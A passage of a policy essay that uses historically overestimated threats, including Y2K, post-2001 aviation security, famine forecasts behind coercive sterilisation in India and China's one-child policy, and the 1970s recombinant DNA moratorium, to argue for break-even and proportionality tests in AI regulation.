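# Historical costs of overestimated technological threats as a guide to proportionate AI policy

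## What counts as an overestimated threat and how its cost is measured

When governments have to act against a danger before anyone can observe it, they rely on a threat estimate, a stated judgement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Some threat estimates have proved far too high, and some of the policies based on them did more harm than they prevented. The main cases since the 1960s are coercive birth control in response to forecasts of overpopulation, early limits on recombinant DNA research (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), the American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, US export controls on encryption and fast computers, and US rules on work with dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001. The danger was overestimated in some of these cases but not in all. The history is relevant to artificial intelligence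 (AI) because estimates of its dangers also go beyond what has been observed, and governments are already writing rules in response to them.

Population growth belongs with the other cases, though it is not a technology, because computer models and expert forecasts drove emergency policy on it, much as they do in debates about new technologies.

### Three errors and two kinds of mistake

A threat counts as overestimated only when a government puts the probability or size of the harm too high. A government can also overreact because it expects too much of the measure it chose or underestimates what that measure will cost. Critics often confuse these errors. For example, the US Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on passenger flights. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) put its cost at $1.2 billion a year and called its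 effectiveness doubtful. Someone could fully share the government's view of the hijacking threat and still think the marshals are not worth the money.

A false positive is a case in which government acted against a danger that later evidence showed to be absent or much smaller than thought. A false negative is a case in which government ignored a real danger or acted too late. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, define false positives more strictly. Regulators must have acted, and later science must show with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent on a scale from climate research) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer fails this test because no regulator acted on it. Mobile phones fail it because, although most reviews found no likely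 hazard from less than ten years of use, there was too little data to show that longer use was safe.

Most of the 88 alleged false positives that Hansen and Tickner collected did not qualify, partly because the standard excludes any case in which scientists cannot confidently rule out the harm. The looser definition suits the historical cases better, because hardly any of the feared harms had a true probability of zero.

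A false positive does not prove that the decision was bad. If forecasters correctly give a harm a 10 percent chance, it will still fail to occur nine times in ten. A fair judgement of the officials depends on what they could have known when they acted, and a single outcome is weak evidence of that.

### The missing counterfactual

When a predicted harm never occurs, the warning may still have been right, because the policy it prompted may have prevented the harm. Judging the warning requires knowing what would have happened without that policy, which nobody can observe.

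The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, illustrates the difficulty. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900, and experts warned of widespread failures on 1 January 2000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and the date passed with only minor faults. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem credited the repairs for this outcome in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) and judged the spending necessary.

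In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) drew the opposite conclusion from the same uneventful rollover, using places that had prepared little to estimate what would have happened without the repairs. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern European countries almost ignored the problem, and many small American firms were not ready. None of them had significant trouble. There was also an earlier sign that the forecasts were wrong. The consultancy Gartner expected about 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, yet no critical system had failed by then. Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, organisations could have repaired faults as they appeared.

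One weakness of the comparison is that, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out, software patches went out worldwide, so countries that did not prepare benefited from the work of those that did. Quiggin answered arguments of this type by saying that Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, should then perhaps have copied Italy. That may be good advice for one country but not for all of them, because somebody had to write the patches.

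Better evidence of overestimation came from testing the hazard directly. In late 1998 and early 1999, projections put the failure rate of chips embedded in equipment at 2 to 3 percent. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs to other systems can hardly account for a gap of that size. So the estimate for embedded chips was badly wrong, but date faults in ordinary software were real. In surveys before the rollover, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. It is still unknown how much of the $100 billion was excess. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of costs and benefits after the event, and suggested that officials had overspent because anyone who argued for doing less risked blame for a failure, while those who argued for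 doing more could always credit a quiet New Year to their precautions.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a harm would cause a loss *L*, and that it has a probability *p* of occurring if government does nothing. A measure costs *C* and averts a share *r* of the loss. In the notation used here, the formula that Stewart and Mueller apply to aviation security reads:

net benefit = *p* × *r* × *L* − *C*

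The measure pays when the net benefit exceeds zero, which happens when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert if the harm were coming. For example, a measure that costs $100 million and would avert half of a $10 billion loss saves $5 billion if the harm is coming. Since $100 million is 2 percent of $5 billion, the measure is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is above 2 percent. Cost and probability must cover the same period, so an annual cost gives an annual probability.

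The arithmetic also separates the three errors. If the measure would avert only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises from 2 to 4 percent. If it also costs three times what its sponsors expected, the threshold reaches 12 percent. A government that correctly put the danger at 5 percent would then have adopted a measure that was not worth its cost, even though it had not overestimated the threat.

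Officials do not need a precise probability to use the method. They need to judge only whether the true figure lies above or below the threshold. Stewart and Mueller calculated thresholds for three defences against a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001:

| Measure | Attacks needed for the measure to pay |
|---|---|
| Secondary barriers that block the way to the cockpit while its door is open | One in 200 years (0.5 percent a year) |
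| Armed pilots | One in 50 years (2 percent a year) |
| Air marshals | More than two a year |

These are attacks that would have succeeded without the measure. The results depend on estimates of how much each layer of security contributes, and on the assumption that the layers work independently, which Stewart and Mueller concede may not always hold. Still, the thresholds differ by a factor of more than four hundred even though the threat and the loss are the same in every row. Knowing the size of the terrorist threat would therefore not have been enough to decide whether all three measures were worth buying.

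US agencies use a related calculation, called break-even analysis, when they cannot put a figure on a benefit. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends that they work out how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to cover the cost. His example is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which the Department of Transportation expected to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. The department went ahead partly because the victims were often small children, sometimes run over by their own parents, and the usual money value of a life did not capture that. Sunstein put the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions, so the unmeasured benefits had to be worth at least that much to justify the rule.

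Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk will do much better at setting bounds on it. They may leave unlikely disasters out of the range, as they did before the 2001 attacks and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. This affects the choice of *L*. A loss that would be $1 billion in nine cases out of ten and $91 billion in the tenth averages $10 billion. In the example above, entering the most likely loss gives a threshold of 20 percent, while entering the average gives 2 percent. The average is the right figure, but almost all of it comes from the disastrous case, which officials find hardest to imagine.

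### Which costs to count

The cost *C* includes more than the budgeted amount. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people who work under US biosecurity rules and traced the rules' effects. The direct effects of compliance are spending, staff time and frustration among researchers. These lead to indirect effects, as scientists delay or abandon projects, trained people leave the field and institutions close whole programmes. Eventually, a country may lose capabilities it later needs, including the ability to respond to the danger the rules address.

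There is less evidence for the later effects in this sequence. Berger and colleagues found some figures for compliance but little or nothing on the later effects, which they did not try to estimate. They also spoke to a limited number of people, who had reason to emphasize their burdens. The interviews therefore show that such costs exist, but not how large they are.

The less visible costs have been large where someone has tried to add them up. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* puts the extra direct spending on US homeland security at $690 billion for 2001 to 2011, in 2010 dollars, and other costs at a further $417 billion, so counting only spending would miss more than a third of the total. The $417 billion includes $100 billion for passengers' time in airport screening and $32 billion for additional road deaths among people who drove to avoid it.

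According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), 36.7 percent of the US rules in a count for 2023 had no figures for either costs or benefits. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom the article cites, think such gaps may be producing too much regulation in some places and too little in others.

### What the formula leaves out

*C* captures coercion poorly. An economist can price a lost working day, but a price for a forced sterilisation would miss most of what is wrong with it. In a milder case, Sunstein argues that even if people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year for independent access to public toilets, government should not necessarily value the access at $200, because disability law does not exist to provide rights only to those who would pay for them. The same reasoning applies to rights that a measure takes away. It also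 matters who bears the cost, since $100 million shared by all taxpayers is different from $100 million that falls on a few thousand people who had no say.

Stewart and Mueller treat a small chance of a large loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, arguing that governments can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. But no government could absorb an irreversible loss such as the end of its own society. For risks on that scale, the legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, proposes the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, even if nobody can calculate the odds. Tokson limits the rule to "nontrivial" risks, as any workable version must, since otherwise every imaginable disaster would justify every expense. But deciding which risks are trivial again requires a judgement about probability.

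The formula also compares acting now with never acting, although a government can often wait and learn. If the harm addressed by the $100 million measure has a 3 percent probability, acting at once has an expected net benefit of $50 million. If a year of research would reveal for certain whether the harm is coming, the government could wait and pay for the measure only in the 3 percent of cases where it was needed. The expected net benefit would then rise to $147 million, minus the cost of the research. However, the harm may strike during that year. Before subtracting the cost of the research, waiting is still the better choice unless a coming harm has more than roughly a two in three chance of striking within the year. Acting at once is also better if the research would settle little.

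### Rules, precaution and proportionality

Some rules produce knowledge about an activity while allowing it to continue. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. More precisely, process regulation requires registration, reporting, testing or disclosure without forbidding an activity, while substantive regulation forbids the activity, limits it or requires permission for it.

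Casper and colleagues argue that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, which help produce the missing evidence. Their argument about information is sound, but their claim that the downside of a registration rule is practically negligible is weaker. The scientists Berger and colleagues interviewed said that review requirements took up time on every proposal reviewed, including the many that turned out to be outside the policy's scope.

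Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, separates weak versions of the principle from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein does not object to the weak version but thinks the strong one gives no guidance, because regulation also carries risks. For example, long testing of a new drug protects patients from a harmful product but withholds a useful one from others, and a ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal.

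Precaution concerns how much evidence a government needs before it acts, while proportionality limits the burden it may then impose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains the EU law test for proportionality and applies it to AI evaluations. Under this test, a measure must be suitable, meaning it contributes effectively to a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning no equally effective alternative is less restrictive; and balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

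A measure can pass the break-even test and still fail on necessity. Stewart and Mueller in effect make a necessity argument when they propose cockpit barriers, more money for armed pilots and a 75 percent cut to the air marshals. They expect this package to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year with at most a negligible effect on security. Scientific doubt may excuse EU regulators for acting early, but the measure they choose must still pass the three-part proportionality test.

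## Population forecasts and coercive birth control, 1968 to 2015

In the 1960s the world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. Many scientists and officials expected such growth to outrun the food supply. Over the next two decades India and China set numerical targets for limiting births and forced unwilling people to comply. Both programmes did great harm. Scholars still disagree about how far the forecasts caused these programmes and about how many births China's prevented.

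### Ehrlich's famine forecast

In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford entomologist known for research on butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne. Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was already lost and expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death in the 1970s. The book also contains the line "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. It had sold more than two million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation, and Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

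Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more children. He also wanted Washington to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help, according to Demsas (2026) in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

The forecast failed within the decade. The world death rate fell during the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people, not the hundreds of millions predicted, and war and government policy contributed heavily to the worst of them. Ehrlich had doubted that India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, but by then it had added roughly 170 million and was growing enough grain to build up reserves.

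### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made quite different claims from Ehrlich's book, though critics often group the two. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international circle of industrialists, officials and scientists. It reported results from World3, a computer model that tracks five quantities for the whole world from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food production, non-renewable resources and pollution. The model starts with estimates for 1900, calculates how much each quantity changes over a short interval given the levels of the others, and repeats the calculation until it reaches 2100.

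Population and capital tend to grow exponentially in the model, because more people have more children and factories make the machines for more factories. The links between the model's five quantities limit this growth. The standard run begins with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As industry exhausts the richest deposits, it has to use more of its capital to extract the rest, leaving less to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output eventually falls, farms lose the fertiliser and equipment they depend on, and death rates rise. Delays make the fall steeper. For example, population keeps growing for decades after conditions change because so many young people have yet to have children.

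The modellers then changed the assumptions to see whether the collapse would go away:

| Run | What the modellers changed | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Scarce resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the initial stock | Pollution |
| Technology | Ample resources, pollution controls, higher farm yields, perfect birth control | Several limits together, before 2100 |
| Stabilised world | Better technology, with population held constant from 1975 and industrial capital from 1990 | Deliberate policy, with no collapse by 2100 |

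None of these runs showed a worldwide famine in the 1970s. In the standard run, population kept rising well into the twenty-first century, and Meadows and colleagues warned readers to treat the curves as tendencies, not as values for particular years. They concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if nothing changed. That period has not ended, so the conclusion cannot yet be judged.

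The belief that the book predicted the end of oil by 1992 comes from a table about exponential growth. If known reserves would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* a year, they will last

*T* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

Known oil reserves in 1970 would have lasted 31 years at a constant rate of use, but only 20 years if use kept growing by 3.9 percent a year. Five times those reserves would have lasted 155 years at the constant rate, but only 50 with the same growth. The table showed how little extra reserves help when consumption compounds, but it did not forecast that no more oil would be found.

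The more serious criticism concerns how the model treated technology. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex reran the model with small but continuous yearly improvements in resource discovery, recycling and pollution control, and the collapse no longer occurred. Meadows and colleagues had mostly added technology in single steps, which exponential growth will always overtake. The result therefore depended on whether technology also improves exponentially, which the model could not establish. Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison with observed data found a close fit both to a run that ends in collapse and to one in which technology prevents the worst. The fit is weak evidence for either run because the two had barely begun to diverge by then.

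### India's Emergency

Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Its influence in India can only have been partial, since the government had started a national family planning programme in 1952 and was already setting targets when *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968.

Foreign pressure was also older. American foundations had advised India on birth control since the 1950s, and the Indian History Collective quotes an observer as saying that the government did whatever the Ford Foundation told it to do in family planning. After the monsoon failed in 1965, India depended on American wheat. President Lyndon Johnson released it in small instalments while pressing for farm reform and a stronger birth control programme. The World Bank began lending for population projects in India in 1972.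 Its president, Robert McNamara, visited at the height of the sterilisation campaign in November 1976 and praised the government's determination.

By then, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties under the Emergency, which lasted from June 1975 to March 1977. A national population policy of April 1976 made part of the central government's aid to the states depend on their family planning results and let them make sterilisation compulsory. Under this pressure, some officials withheld ration cards from people who refused the operation, and some schoolteachers lost pay if they did not bring in enough candidates. Aiyar (2025) links the intensity of the drive to the prime minister's son Sanjay Gandhi, who held no government office and used family planning to build up his power in the ruling party. In September 1976 alone, doctors carried out over 1.7 million sterilisations,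 as many as in an average year of the preceding decade.

*Data on Sterilization* (Ministry of Home Affairs, India, 2025) reproduces the official totals from a commission of inquiry that the next government set up under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice. In 1975–76 the central government set a target of 2,485,000 sterilisations and the states reported 2,624,755. In 1976–77 the target was 4,255,500 and the reported number was 8,132,209. Delhi carried out almost five times its quota and Madhya Pradesh nearly four times. The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

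About one death was reported for every 6,000 sterilisations over the two years. This is a minimum, because the count includes only deaths that families reported. It also excludes people killed for resisting. According to Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation*, police fire killed more than a dozen people in Old Delhi and more than 50 in Muzaffarnagar. Nobody knows how many of the eight million sterilisations were coerced. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 whether the records distinguish forced from voluntary operations, the ministry gave no such breakdown.

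The campaign also damaged India's family planning programme. Indira Gandhi lost the 1977 election heavily, sterilisations collapsed, and Live History India reports that no party wanted to take up family planning afterwards. When the programme recovered, it focused on women, for whom the operation is riskier. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015–16 survey in which female sterilisation accounted for 36 percent and male sterilisation for 0.3 percent. Kerala, one of the few states that missed its 1976–77 target, was later the first large state to reach replacement-level fertility, the roughly 2.1 births per woman at which a population eventually stops growing. It had unusually high female literacy and good basic health care.

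### Song Jian's projections

China was enforcing birth limits before anyone there published a forecast of disaster. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, describe the campaign that began in the early 1970s under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". It required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. The total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates, fell from nearly 6 in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade.

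The leadership wanted to go further because it was looking for any way to raise income per head, and it began to consider a one-child limit in 1978. Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the study of control systems, supplied the scientific case. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) recounts that he had the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. He also had computers, which few of China's professional demographers had.

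Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned in 1980 that China's population would reach 4.26 billion by 2080, more than four times its size at the time. They assumed that fertility would stay at three births per woman for a century. As a rough calculation, about 48.5 percent of babies are girls, and if 93 percent of them survive to childbearing age, three births produce 1.35 potential mothers. Each generation is then 35 percent larger than the last. Over a hundred years, or about 3.7 generations, the population triples, and the large number of young people already alive in 1980 adds roughly another 40 percent, bringing the total to a little over four billion. At two births per woman, each generation is about 10 percent smaller than the last, so the population stops growing once the people who were young in 1980 have grown old.

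Song's arithmetic was sound, but he was wrong to present a fertility rate that had halved in ten years, and was already below three births per woman, as though it might stay constant for the next hundred. World3 had other faults, but Meadows and colleagues avoided this one by having fertility fall as incomes rose.

Song's group also estimated the population that China's food, water and economy could support at a good standard of living, and this second number did more than the first to rule out a milder policy. The group's optimum was 700 million or less by about 2080, but the 1982 census counted 1.008 billion people. A two-child limit would have stopped growth, but shrinking the population by almost a third within a century required a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than to two, so accepting the optimum more or less meant accepting the one-child policy.

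The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done the most to reconstruct how these numbers reached the leadership. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) argues that Song, who had the resources of defence science and the confidence of an elite scientist, adapted the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only one. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the empirical basis was flimsy because China had no reliable population data at the time. Liang Zhongtang objected in key meetings that rural families would find a single child unthinkable. He proposed two children, with late marriage and wide spacing, but Song's side won. The party announced the policy in an open letter in September 1980 and passed no law, because some senior leaders were sceptical (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

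How much of this came from the Club of Rome is uncertain. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* disputes the connection to the Club, because the one Western work that Greenhalgh shows Song citing, *A Blueprint for Survival* (1972), was not the Club's and used no world model. This is a strong objection to the claim that Song borrowed World3, since his projections did not include resources, capital or pollution. But the leadership still accepted a simple extrapolation as science, which is the more important point.

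Song's influence is also easy to exaggerate. Whyte and colleagues point out that China's leaders were considering a one-child limit before they saw his projections, although the state newspaper China Daily credits him with helping the leadership to formulate the policy. The projections gave the leaders a justification and helped to defeat the two-child alternative. Without Song, China would probably still have had coercive birth control, perhaps in a milder form.

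### Enforcement in China and its after-effects

Coercion peaked in 1983. Whyte and colleagues report that China performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices that year. From 1984 the government allowed most rural couples a second child if the first was a girl. In 1991 it made local officials personally responsible for birth targets. Officials who missed them could be denied promotion or even lose their jobs, however well they had performed otherwise.

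Many provinces fined parents two to three times an average annual salary for unauthorised births, and later sometimes four to eight times, according to *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017). Some families hid children from the authorities, and others abandoned them, usually daughters. Foreign families later adopted 120,000 children from state orphanages.

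China's birth limits also contributed to a skewed sex ratio at birth. Normally about 105 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. In the series Goodkind uses, China's ratio rose from 107 in 1980 to 110 in 1990, 115 in 2000 and almost 117 in 2010. At the 2010 ratio, about one in eleven expected girls was missing, mostly because parents used ultrasound to identify female fetuses and then had abortions. The birth limits were not the only cause. South Korea, which had no quotas, reached a similar ratio around 1990, when a strong preference for sons combined with falling fertility and cheap scans. But a couple allowed only one birth has only one chance of a son, and China's rural exception made the preference for sons part of the rules. China's 2020 census counted about 35 million more males than females.

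Ageing came later. People aged 65 and over were 14 percent of China's population in 2020, and the Taipei Times (2023) carried a projection that even if fertility recovered to 1.1 births per woman, the population would fall to 1.08 billion by 2050 and 440 million by 2100. The United Nations projects a slower decline, in which the population could drop below one billion by 2070, Polytechnique Insights reports. These long-range projections deserve the same caution as Song's projections of growth. Ageing is more certain, because most people who will be old in 2050 are already adults. Scientific American lists rising incomes, education, urbanisation and better access to contraception as causes alongside the one-child policy.

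### What the forecasts missed

World population more than doubled after 1968, from about 3.5 billion to over 8 billion, but food supply grew faster and the famine Ehrlich expected did not happen. Plant breeders led by the American agronomist Norman Borlaug had developed short, sturdy wheat varieties that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. With fertiliser and irrigation, these varieties raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. This was the start of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops across Asia and Latin America, which was already under way when Ehrlich was writing.

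The growth rate of world population peaked in the late 1960s, at about the time *The Population Bomb* appeared, and has fallen since. Fertility dropped in dozens of countries that never used compulsion. Whyte and colleagues looked at 16 countries with birth rates similar to China's in 1970, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea. By 1998 their average birth rate had fallen by 38 percent, from 35.6 to 22 per thousand people.

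In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time, invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet that their prices would rise. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, but all five metals were cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because metal prices rise and fall with the business cycle, and Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) found that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods since 1900. It also did not cover food, the subject of his most serious prediction.

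Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated the Green Revolution. He also argued that falling birth rates, which he had called for, had helped prevent the famines. In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that the book was still useful "despite its flaws", in a passage reproduced by the Environment & Society Portal. Other defenders go further and say the warnings helped bring about the agricultural response, which would mean the forecast helped prevent the famines it predicted.

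*The Population Bomb* appeared in 1968, too late to have prompted the Green Revolution. Borlaug began work in Mexico in 1944, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of his seed in 1966. Earlier warnings had more influence. Fear of hunger in growing populations was one reason the Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for crop research, and Johnson's pressure on India included farm reform. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he described the new crops as a breathing space that would not last unless population growth slowed. Concern about population and food therefore did some good through plant breeding and voluntary contraception, but this does not justify the sterilisation camps.

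### Did China's policy prevent 400 million births?

Chinese officials long defended the birth control policy by claiming it had prevented 400 million births. Whether that is true depends on how Chinese fertility would have changed without the policy.

Whyte and colleagues traced the figure of 400 million averted births to a study that China's birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The researchers drew a straight line through the birth rate from 1950 to 1970, when it fell from 37.0 to 33.4 per thousand, and extended the line to 1998. China recorded 338 million fewer births than the line projected. Officials later raised the estimate to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the fall in fertility during the 1970s.

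Whyte and colleagues call the resulting claim "entirely bogus". They argue that the straight line gives 28.4 births per thousand in 1998, while the 16 comparable countries averaged 22.0. It also ignores economic growth, which was faster in China than in any of the 16 and would have lowered the birth rate further. At least 70 percent of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy, and fertility then fluctuated for most of the 1980s without a lasting decline.

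Their comparison weakens the official figure less than the wording suggests. China's actual birth rate in 1998 was about 15.6 per thousand. Replacing the straight line with the 16-country average halves the gap for that year, from 12.8 to 6.4.

Goodkind, an American demographer, made this his starting point. He complained that the critics had never worked out what their own comparison implied, and did so himself, projecting China's population from 1970 as if its fertility had followed other countries' paths:

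| Fertility path from 1970 | Population in 2015 | Fewer people by 2015 because of birth control | Highest population by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's own | 1.35 billion | – | 1.38 billion |
| Vietnam's | 1.71 billion | 360 million | 1.93 billion |
| The critics' 16 countries | 1.87 billion | 520 million | 2.16 billion |
| India's | 2.29 billion | 940 million | 3.26 billion |

Goodkind considers the second and third rows the most defensible. The totals are large partly because they include descendants, such as the children that a girl not born in 1975 would have had in 2000. By 2012, most of the missing births are children whose mothers were never born.

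By the critics' comparison, the official figure looks reasonable for everything China did after 1970. The dispute is about the effect of the one-child policy alone. Critics have estimated that it prevented around 100 million births, while Goodkind attributes 400 million of his 520 million to it. He argues that fertility would otherwise have rebounded after 1980 because the government had lowered the minimum marriage age, couples wanted to make up for births they had lost in the 1970s, and the break-up of collective farms had weakened the system that monitored them.

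Some rebound in fertility is plausible, but the 400 million figure requires an enormous one. It is based on the assumption that, without the one-child policy, China's fertility would have followed the 16-country average, which was 4.6 births per woman in 1980 and 4.0 in 1985. China's rate had already dropped below three. Without the one-child limit, the government would almost certainly have kept some version of the two-child campaign, so 400 million is better read as an upper bound.

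Goodkind's evidence for the 1990s is more persuasive. Most of the drop from 2.2 to 1.5 births per woman came by the middle of that decade, soon after the 1991 crackdown and before most of China's economic boom. When income per head first passed $3,000, adjusted for local prices, fertility was 1.5 in China, 1.9 in Vietnam, and 2.1 or higher in India, Thailand, South Korea and Japan. Economic growth alone does not explain why China's fertility was so much lower. The policy probably prevented more births than its critics accept, but considerably fewer than 400 million.

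As an experiment, China let Yicheng County in Shanxi Province keep a two-child limit with late marriage. Supporters of reform pointed out that fertility there stayed low. The result is hard to interpret, though, because later research found that Yicheng enforced its looser quota harshly and that its birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s.

### Which errors the two governments made

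Both governments overestimated the threat. India was wrong mainly about food, while China was also wrong about how large its population would become, even if Goodkind's estimates are correct. His two preferred scenarios, which assume no one-child policy, peak at around 1.9 and 2.2 billion people, roughly half of what Song projected for 2080. The demographer Yi Fuxian, a long-time opponent of the policy, wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without restrictions.

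To treat population growth as a harm, the forecasters also had to assume that each additional person would leave the others poorer or hungrier. This assumption proved less accurate than their population projections. India's population has since overtaken China's, at over 1.4 billion, and India exports grain. Because more people are not a harm in themselves, the number of births averted cannot serve as the benefit in a cost-benefit calculation. It measures how much a policy reduced births without showing whether anyone was better off.

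The Chinese leadership also expected too much from the one-child rule. Even after the enormous campaign of 1983, fertility at the end of the decade was no lower than the two-child campaign might have made it. John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that Liang's proposal would have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. If so, the one-child limit failed the test of necessity from the start, even for a government that fully believed in the threat, because a much less burdensome measure would have met its own goal. The success of South Korea and Taiwan with voluntary programmes and economic growth also suggests that the limit was unnecessary.

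Neither government gave much weight to the harm done to the people on whom it imposed the operations, and China also overlooked effects that took decades to appear. One possible benefit is that China had fewer children to support, so a larger share of its population was of working age between about 1980 and 2010, which probably added to its growth. But the small generations born in those years now have to support the larger ones before them, which offsets part of that gain.

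### From birth limits to birth subsidies

China was slow to abandon the one-child policy. According to the Jamaica Gleaner, Song, by then a state councillor, persuaded President Jiang Zemin to strengthen it after the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and fertility fell below replacement level within two years. It stayed there for more than two decades. In 2013 the government allowed couples to have a second child if either parent was an only child, and in late 2015 it announced that all couples could have two.

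Few couples responded to the looser limits. Goodkind suggests that a generation of harsh enforcement had changed how many children parents wanted, so the limits no longer constrained anyone. The government raised the limit to three children in 2021 and dropped the fines, but fertility kept falling. Zhang writes in *China's Demographic Crisis and the Return to 400 Million* that it fell from 1.3 to 1.01 births per woman in three years, a drop that took South Korea 17 years.

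Since 2025 the Chinese government has paid parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. In January 2026 it ended a tax exemption for contraceptives that dated from the years when it was trying to reduce births. China recorded 7.9 million births in 2025, less than half the number in 2016, the first year of the two-child policy.

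## Recombinant DNA and swine flu, 1974 to 1982

Two American responses to biological dangers in the 1970s ended much sooner than China's one-child policy, which lasted 35 years. Scientists and officials wrote strict rules for recombinant DNA research and loosened them in steps as evidence came in. The government committed in a single decision to vaccinating the whole country against swine flu, then stopped the vaccinations after two and a half months because the vaccine appeared to be paralysing people.

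### The moratorium and Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA from almost any organism, join it to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) and grow it in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The choice of host caused concern because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, colonise people and give them cancer. Bacteria with a new toxin or new antibiotic resistance might cause infections that doctors could not treat. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

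In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses. Berg had already postponed a tumour virus experiment of his own. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo calls the response to the new technique remarkably swift. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers are generally thought to have observed it.

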